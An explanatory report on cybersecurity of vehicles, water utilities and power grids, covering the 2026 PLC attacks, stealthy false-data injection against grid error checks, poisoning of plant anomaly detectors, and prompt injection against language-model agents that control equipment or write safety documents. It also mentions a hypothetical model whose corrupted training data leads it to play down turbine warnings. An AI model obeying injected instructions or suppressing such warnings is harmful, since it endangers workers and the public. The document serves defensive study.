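UN Regulation 155, in force since January 2021, is the main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity. The European Union has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. Manufacturers must run a cybersecurity management system, assess and reduce the risks to each type of vehicle, and monitor for new attacks after sale. The United States is not a party to the agreement behind the regulation, so the regulation does not apply to cars sold only there.

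The regulation defines cybersecurity as protecting vehicles and their functions from threats to electrical or electronic components. Its list of threats includes sensor interference and false satellite messages. A laser aimed at a lidar fits that description well, but an altered speed limit sign fits less easily because the camera receives ordinary light and records it correctly. An approval authority could still ask whether the manufacturer had considered such signs in its risk assessment, but the regulation does not clearly require testing against them.

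The newer UN rules deal with how well automated vehicles drive. A forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted them on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, lists passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles among those covered.

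The regulation is not yet in force. According to a United Nations notice (2026), the UN received the text on 28 July and gave it the draft number 185. It will count as adopted unless enough participating countries object within six months of the notice, so the decision will come in early 2027 at the earliest.

According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the regulation centres on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle does not pose an unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must also have a safety management system. This approach could cover attacks that don't involve tampering with the car's computers, since a car that obeys a false sign is unsafe whatever the reason. How thoroughly it does so will depend on whether the manufacturer lists deliberate deception as a hazard in its safety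 case and whether the authority accepts a safety case that omits it.

A manufacturer could look for guidance in ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, a voluntary specification that the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024. It applies only to safety-related systems that use AI in production road vehicles other than mopeds. It focuses on machine learning and describes properties that a manufacturer can use to argue that an AI system is free of unreasonable risk.

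ISO says the specification covers dangerous behaviour caused by "output insufficiencies", systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI elements. Reading a 35 mph sign as 85 because of tape on it is an insufficient output whether the tape got there by accident or on purpose, so a manufacturer that follows the specification should test how its model handles damaged and unusual signs. But tests for accidental damage usually sample the most common changes, and a model that passes them on dirty, faded and bent signs can still fail on a change an attacker has chosen.

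## Water and energy controllers, and AI in industrial control

Waterworks operators often monitor pumps and tanks only as numbers on a screen, because the equipment may be kilometres away. In 2026 attackers falsified such numbers at US sites and altered the programs that keep machinery within safe limits. As far as is publicly known, those programs contained no AI. But plants also use machine learning to predict failures and detect anomalies, and researchers have shown in experiments that false data can mislead it.

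### Sensor, controller, screen and operator

In a town's water tower, a sensor measures the water level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that controls a physical process. The PLC repeatedly runs a short program, which might start a pump when the level falls to 3 metres, stop it at 5 metres and raise an alarm at 5.5 metres. Engineers often write such programs in ladder logic, a graphical language that looks like a wiring diagram. They load the program onto the PLC in a project file, which also holds the PLC's settings.

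The operator watches the level on a human-machine interface (HMI), a screen that shows values from the PLC and can send commands to it. A larger utility collects data from many PLCs in a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. Engineers call all these computers operational technology (OT) to distinguish them from office computers.

The operator knows only what the PLC reports, so a false display can cause harm even if every other part works. If an attacker makes the screen show a nearly full tower when the tower is nearly empty, the operator may switch off the pump. The tower then runs dry and the pressure in the pipes drops, which can let untreated groundwater seep in.

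A false display can also hide damage. Suppose a water tower is 6 metres deep and the water stands at 4 metres, rising by half a metre an hour. An attacker has deleted the instructions that stop the pump and raise the alarm, so the tower overflows after four hours. If the screen still shows 4 metres, the operators may not learn of the overflow until a neighbour phones them.

The best-known attack of this kind is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. It recorded readings from normal operation and replayed them to the control room while it changed the centrifuges' speed.

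### Altered programs and false displays in 2026

On 7 April 2026 the FBI, CISA and four other US agencies published advisory AA26-097A about attacks on PLCs at water utilities, energy companies and local governments. The current version, the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), dates from 22 July.

The attackers looked for poorly protected PLCs connected directly to the internet. They accessed these controllers from rented servers, using the programming software that manufacturers sell to engineers. In CSIS's *The Iranian Cyber Threat to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, Nikita Shah judges that the attacks were probably not especially sophisticated.

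In April the FBI reported that the attackers had copied project files and changed the data on operators' displays. The July update adds that they had also changed and deleted control logic, including reusable blocks of code that one program can call in many places. These changes disabled critical shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe condition without an alert to operators.

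At one site, the attackers loaded a project file that kept the logic for running downstream equipment but overrode the instructions that maintained safe operating limits. The plant could therefore have seemed to work normally. The equivalent attack on an insulin pump would leave the dosing program alone and remove the maximum dose. Safety limits give little protection if an attacker can rewrite them over the same connection as the controller's other code. A float switch wired directly to a water pump's power supply is much cruder, but attackers can't reprogram it remotely.

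Some victims had operational disruption and financial losses, and the advisory mentions no injuries. It does not name or count the victims or describe which readings were false, so readers cannot tell how close any site came to an accident. The agencies attribute the campaign to a group affiliated with Iran and think it escalated in response to the war with the United States and Israel.

A similar campaign began in November 2023, when a group called CyberAv3ngers compromised at least 75 devices made by the Israeli company Unitronics. According to the FBI, the group left a message on the screens announcing the hack. IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026) contrasts this defacement with the recent interference in control logic. The contrast is slightly overstated, because the July advisory notes that the 2023 attackers also replaced ladder logic with their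 own code, which investigators still find on devices. Still, a defaced screen is easier for an operator to notice than a plausible false value.

*The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (30 November 2026), by Palo Alto Networks' security research group Unit 42, traces CyberAv3ngers' later attacks. According to IntelFusions' summary, the attackers spent 18 months building up and rotating their rented servers, and targeted organisations in the United Kingdom as well as the United States. They probably used standard engineering software, so their traffic could look like authorised maintenance.

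The agencies' first recommendation is to take PLCs off the public internet. They also advise utilities to compare each running program with a trusted copy, and to check backups before restoring them in case they also contain the attacker's logic. Some PLCs have a physical switch that blocks remote changes. Operators should check the program before using the switch, because it would also lock in an attacker's version.

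### The lockouts at water utilities in July

A different kind of attack began days after the update. According to the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), utilities in at least seven states reported incidents between 27 and 30 July. The attackers changed the PLCs' passwords and network addresses, which prevented staff from monitoring the equipment and, in some cases, from controlling it.

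The incidents caused flooding and loss of pressure, and WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026) adds that some utilities had to tell customers to boil their water. In August, CISA said that more than 100 systems had been targeted in July, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted*. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* reports the agency's view that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption. That view may understate the effect on towns under boil-water notices, though officials saw no evidence that the attacks had made drinking water unsafe, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*.

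A lockout is easier to notice than a false display. ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026) reports that staff in Braham, Minnesota, noticed that the well supplying the water tower was malfunctioning. They isolated the system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes. The tower usually holds two days' supply, so nobody lost water. In Plymouth, Minnesota, officials found compromised PLCs at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations, disconnected them and ran the equipment by hand.

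At least one organisation also found altered project files after noticing differences in the ladder logic across several of its sites, a comparison that a utility with a single site could not have made. The FBI noticed that contractors had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, which may have let the attackers reuse a method that had worked once.

The FBI does not attribute the lockouts to anyone in its notice. TechRadar cites a report that a single Iranian state group was probably responsible, but calls this speculation.

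### What a learned model would have concluded

Neither the advisory nor the July notice describes an attack on an AI component. The PLCs ran ladder logic, which engineers write by hand. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) does count ladder logic as AI that does not use machine learning, but the guidance is mainly about learned models.

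Many plants run learned models on data from their PLCs. How such a model would respond to these attacks depends on where the attacker interferes.

| What the attacker changes | What the operator sees | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Only the numbers on the screen | False values | True values from the PLC |
| The values that the PLC reports | False values | The same false values |
| Only the control program | True values, but no alarm | True values, perhaps in an unusual pattern |
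| The program and the reported values | False values and no alarm | False values that look normal |

In the first case, the model could reveal the attack if its output differed from what the screen showed. In the last case, a model given only the water level would indicate that the tower is stable.

A model that also reads the flow meters could do better. Suppose the tower has a floor area of 100 square metres, and the meters show 50 cubic metres an hour more flowing in than out. The level should then rise by half a metre an hour. If the level reading stays at 4 metres, either water is leaving by another route or a reading is false. A model trained on normal data would probably detect the mismatch, unless the attacker had falsified the flow readings as well.

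The false values also go into the plant's historian, the database of past readings, and can corrupt any model that engineers later train on it.

### False readings that pass the power grid's error check

Electricity grids have long had a mathematical check for inconsistent readings. Operators cannot measure every point of a grid, and the sensors they have disagree slightly, so they use state estimation to find the values that best fit all the readings. In its simplest form,

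z = Hx + e,

where z is the list of readings, x is the true state of the grid, and e is the sensors' small errors. H is a table of numbers that describes how each reading depends on the state. The software chooses the estimate x̂ for which the mismatches r = z − Hx̂ have the smallest sum of squares. If that sum is still large, it raises an alarm about bad data.

Liu, Ning and Reiter showed in 2009 that an attacker can change the estimate by any amount without increasing the mismatches. For example, suppose a substation has one incoming power line and two outgoing lines, A and B. Each line has a sensor, and the incoming power should equal the total power on A and B. The two unknowns are the power on A and the power on B, so H has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). All values below are in megawatts, except those in the last column.

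| Readings | A | B | Incoming | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Sum of squared mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True sensor readings | 41 | 60 | 98 | 40 | 59 | 3 |
| A raised by 30 | 71 | 60 | 98 | 60 | 49 | 363 |
| A and incoming both raised by 30 | 71 | 60 | 128 | 70 | 59 | 3 |

Raising one reading makes the sum of squares jump from 3 to 363, which would set off an alarm. Raising two readings together leaves the sum at 3, but makes the estimate for line A 30 megawatts too high. If the line can carry only 65 megawatts, operators may cut off customers to relieve an overload that does not exist. Lowering the same two readings could hide a real overload.

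The same thing works in a grid of any size. The attacker picks a false change c in the state and adds a = Hc to the readings, which become

z + Hc = H(x + c) + e.

These are exactly the readings the sensors would give if the true state were x + c. The estimate therefore moves to x̂ + c, and the mismatches become

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

the same as before. *GenAI-FDIA* (2026), which builds on this result, uses the same linear model. A stricter alarm threshold does not help, because the attack adds nothing for the check to detect.

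The attacker needs to know H and to control every reading that the change affects. Liu, Ning and Reiter proved that with m sensors and n unknowns, controlling any m − n + 1 sensors is always enough, which is two out of three in the example. If the grid company secures any two sensors, the attacker can control only one and the check works again. A company can therefore get a lot of protection by securing a well-chosen subset of its sensors.

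The linear model is a simplification. In a real grid, power depends nonlinearly on voltages and angles, so a false change calculated with H leaves some mismatch. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) describes an attack designed for these conditions. A generative network, related to the one that altered lung scans in CT-GAN, learns from past measurements how power, voltage and angle change together, so the attacker does not need a full description of the grid. The network then changes only the readings that the attacker controls.

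The researchers tested the false data against ten learned detectors and the conventional error checks. They gave each attack a single score that combined how well it avoided detection with how far it moved the estimate. The new attack averaged 18.69% and the best rival 5.61%. The low scores, which are not success rates, suggest that it is still hard to cause a large error without detection.

*GenAI-FDIA* also generates false grid data. Its tests used standard model grids with 14 and 30 connection points, while real transmission grids have thousands. No such attack on a working grid is publicly known.

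### Deceiving detectors trained on plant data

Much of the research on water plants uses SWaT, a small working copy of a water treatment plant in Singapore. *SRLR* (2025) describes the public SWaT dataset, which comes from 51 sensors and actuators. The plant ran normally for seven days, and researchers attacked it over the next four. A detector typically learns from the normal days and raises an alarm when later data look different.

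Replaying old readings, as Stuxnet did, works badly against such a detector unless the attacker controls nearly all the monitored values. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, including one by Erba and colleagues in which replay performed poorly once the attacker controlled fewer than 95% of the values, because the replayed readings no longer matched the true ones. The team had more success changing some readings so that they still fitted the physical relations in the plant. In another experiment, Zizzo and colleagues hid real attacks from a neural network by falsifying the readings of an average of 2.87 of 12 monitored sensors.

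An attacker can also send different values to the controller and the detector. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) mentions a study of water networks in which the PLC received one false value, to cause the damage, and the detector received another, to hide it.

*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* introduces an attack that changes when data arrive but leaves their values intact. A detector that matches readings by arrival time could compare a pump's current state with an old water level. A digital signature that covered only the value would still be valid, so the signature also needs to cover the time of measurement.

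Corrupted training data can do more damage than a false reading because it affects every later decision. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) trained 11 detectors on SWaT data meant to contain only normal operation, to which they added records of real attacks. The added records equalled between 1% and 10% of the normal records. For most detectors, 1% was about 2,800 records, or less than an hour of operation.

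They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The table shows six of the detectors.

| Detector | How it judges a new reading | Attacks missed after clean training | F1 after clean training | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | A neural network tries to reconstruct a sequence of readings | 20% | 0.881 | 0.442 |
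| Local outlier factor | Compares how crowded its surroundings are | 14% | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Nearest neighbours | Measures the distance to similar training records | 23% | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| One-class SVM | Draws a boundary around normal data | 29% | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| PCA | Checks the fit with the main patterns in the data | 31% | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Isolation forest | Counts how many random splits separate it from the rest | 42% | 0.733 | 0.000 |

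The most accurate detectors were among the most sensitive to contaminated training data. At 1% contamination, the LSTM autoencoder's score fell from 0.881 to 0.440, and the nearest-neighbour detector's from 0.848 to 0.335. The nearest-neighbour detector measured the distance to the fifth-closest training record, so five records of an attack were enough to make a repeat of that attack look normal. PCA summarises all the training data together, so a few thousand bad records among hundreds of thousands hardly affect it.

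Ozbek and colleagues favour PCA and the one-class SVM as a compromise between accuracy, robustness and computing time. That seems reasonable for this dataset, although both missed about 30% of attack records even in untampered data. Tampering did not worsen the isolation forest's results, but it already missed 42% of attack records without tampering.

The experiment probably exaggerates the danger to detectors that rely on neighbouring records. For ten of the 11 detectors, the researchers divided the records at random, so an attack record added to the training data could come from the second just before one in the test, making the test record look more familiar than a different attack would have. However, the results may be too optimistic in another respect, because the researchers set the alarm thresholds on clean data, which a utility with a corrupted historian might not have.

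Adding random noise to normal records did little harm. Other work, such as *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025), trains detectors on altered attacks to make the detectors more robust.

### Language models that control equipment

Researchers have also begun to let language models run equipment. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) cites an experiment in which GPT-4, after seeing a few examples, controlled a building's temperature as well as systems trained specifically for control did. Other projects use language models to write PLC programs.

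*Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (2025) tested agents on a simulated mixing plant with blocked pipes, leaks and worn pumps. One agent reads the state of the plant and proposes an action. A conventional program checks the proposal against fixed rules, and only valid actions reach the simulated plant. If the program rejects a proposal, another agent helps produce a new one.

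In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), software translates raw signals from programmable logic controllers (PLCs) into written descriptions of events. Agents with different roles read the descriptions and issue commands in a fixed format.

The rule check in the mixing plant is a safety envelope. As with insulin dosing, it needs its own measurements, for example from a separate level switch. Without them, it may approve filling a full tank that an attacker has made look empty.

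Language models add the risk of prompt injection. Alarm messages, equipment names and technicians' notes can contain instructions, unlike a numeric reading from a level sensor. An attacker who can edit such text might be able to command the agent without falsifying any measurement.

Researchers do not seem to have published an experiment that deceives a plant-control agent this way. The closest evidence is from *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, 2026), which tested instructions hidden in material that language models used to write industrial documents such as safety data sheets and quality records. Success varied widely between models. Instructions to actively falsify content worked best, while the models were better at resisting passively placed requests to override their task. A false safety data sheet could hurt someone, for example by leaving out that two chemicals react. *Downsides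 of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026) describes an apparently hypothetical case in which a model plays down warnings of an overheating turbine after someone corrupts its training data.

### The nine agencies' principles for AI in industrial control

On 3 December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies published a set of principles that is the main official guidance on these systems. The nine agencies are from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The principles classify uses of AI by their distance from the physical process.

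| Part of the organisation | Typical role of AI |
|---|---|
| Sensors and actuators | Provide data for training |
| PLCs and other local controllers | Run small, ready-trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| HMI and SCADA for one process | Look for early signs of faulty equipment |
| Supervision of the whole site | Predict maintenance and advise operators |
| Business networks | Use language models and agents, often on exported data |

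A wrong output near the top of the table affects machinery sooner and leaves people less time to catch it. The agencies urge caution with any AI that directly influences control, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. They also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants.

The principles also warn of drift, for example after a change in the production process. Suppose a waterworks replaces a pump that drew 30 kilowatts with one that does the same work on 24. A model trained on the old pump may treat the 20% drop as a fault and raise an alarm every day. Operators will learn to ignore the alarm, even when the new pump really fails.

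The agencies recommend setting safe limits on what the model may do, monitoring it for drift, and updating it with new data. As with hospital records, engineers should first check the new data for attacks. A work order for the new pump would explain the drop in power, but engineers should investigate any change without such an explanation.

The principles recommend sending data out of the control network without giving the AI system a permanent connection back in, so that the model doesn't become a way into the plant. A cloud service that predicts pump failures, for example, needs only a copy of the readings. An intruder who takes over that service can't command the pump, but can still affect it by giving bad advice that an operator follows. One-way transfer also doesn't check whether the readings were true when they left the network.

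Under the principles, people remain responsible for safety, whatever the model recommends. Operators should be able to check the model's output with another sensor or their own eyes and ears, and should keep up the skills to run the plant by hand. They should also know how the number of false alarms compares with the number of real faults. This advice is sensible but expensive to follow. A small utility may buy AI because it has too few experienced operators, and the ones it has will get less practice once the system is working.

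Every AI function should also fail safely, which generally means returning to conventional automation or manual control when the model's performance falls below a set limit. The 2026 attacks reveal a gap in this plan, because if attackers have rewritten the PLC's program, the conventional automation is compromised and switching to it could make the situation worse. Operators should therefore check the program before falling back on the PLC, and keep a mechanical or manual fallback too.

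### What is advice and what is law

The principles are voluntary, and so are the recommendations in advisory AA26-097A. Binding rules differ greatly between electricity and water.

In the United States, companies that run the high-voltage grid or large power plants must follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. The standards include requirements for access control, patching and recovery plans, and violations can lead to large fines. They do not cover most local distribution networks. They apply to a computer because of its importance to the grid, whether or not it runs AI, and were not written to test how a model responds to false data.

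Water utilities have much lighter duties. A 2018 law requires those serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to their electronic systems, and to prepare an emergency plan. The law does not require any particular protection, and it does not cover Braham, which has fewer than 2,000 residents. In March 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their routine inspections of water systems. Several states and water associations sued, and the agency withdrew the instruction that October.

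The European Union requires larger energy and water companies to manage cybersecurity risks and report serious incidents. Its AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties on accuracy, data poisoning and adversarial examples that apply to medical devices will cover these systems from 2 December 2027. According to the act's introductory text, a component used only for cybersecurity does not count as a safety component. An anomaly detector used only to detect intruders could therefore be exempt from these duties, even though operators might depend on it to detect false readings.

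Specialists in industrial security object that the US government relies too heavily on advice. ASIS International quotes Tatyana Bolton, head of an industry coalition on OT security, who wants a binding federal directive requiring basic protections. Such directives normally bind only federal civilian agencies, so Congress would probably have to act before a town's waterworks had to comply. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) also reported growing support for stricter oversight and more money for utilities.

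Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, argues that "the threat is geopolitical, while the defense is municipal", because small towns have to defend themselves against attackers linked to foreign states. Easterly wants at least $3 billion in new federal grants, some of which would pay for replacing old controllers and for manual controls and physical safety mechanisms. These measures would help a utility whether or not it uses AI. Easterly and AA26-097A also call for manufacturers to sell equipment that is secure from the start, since a town with one part-time technician is unlikely to reconfigure every controller it buys.

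The agencies' principles include several engineering objections to AI in control systems. A model may respond too slowly for equipment with strict timing, and it may not meet the equipment's safety standards. Engineers may also be unable to work out why the model made a decision. The agencies consider it an open question whether current tools for explaining models are good enough for industrial plants. They advise operators to check first whether an established method would work, as a float switch often does for a water tower.
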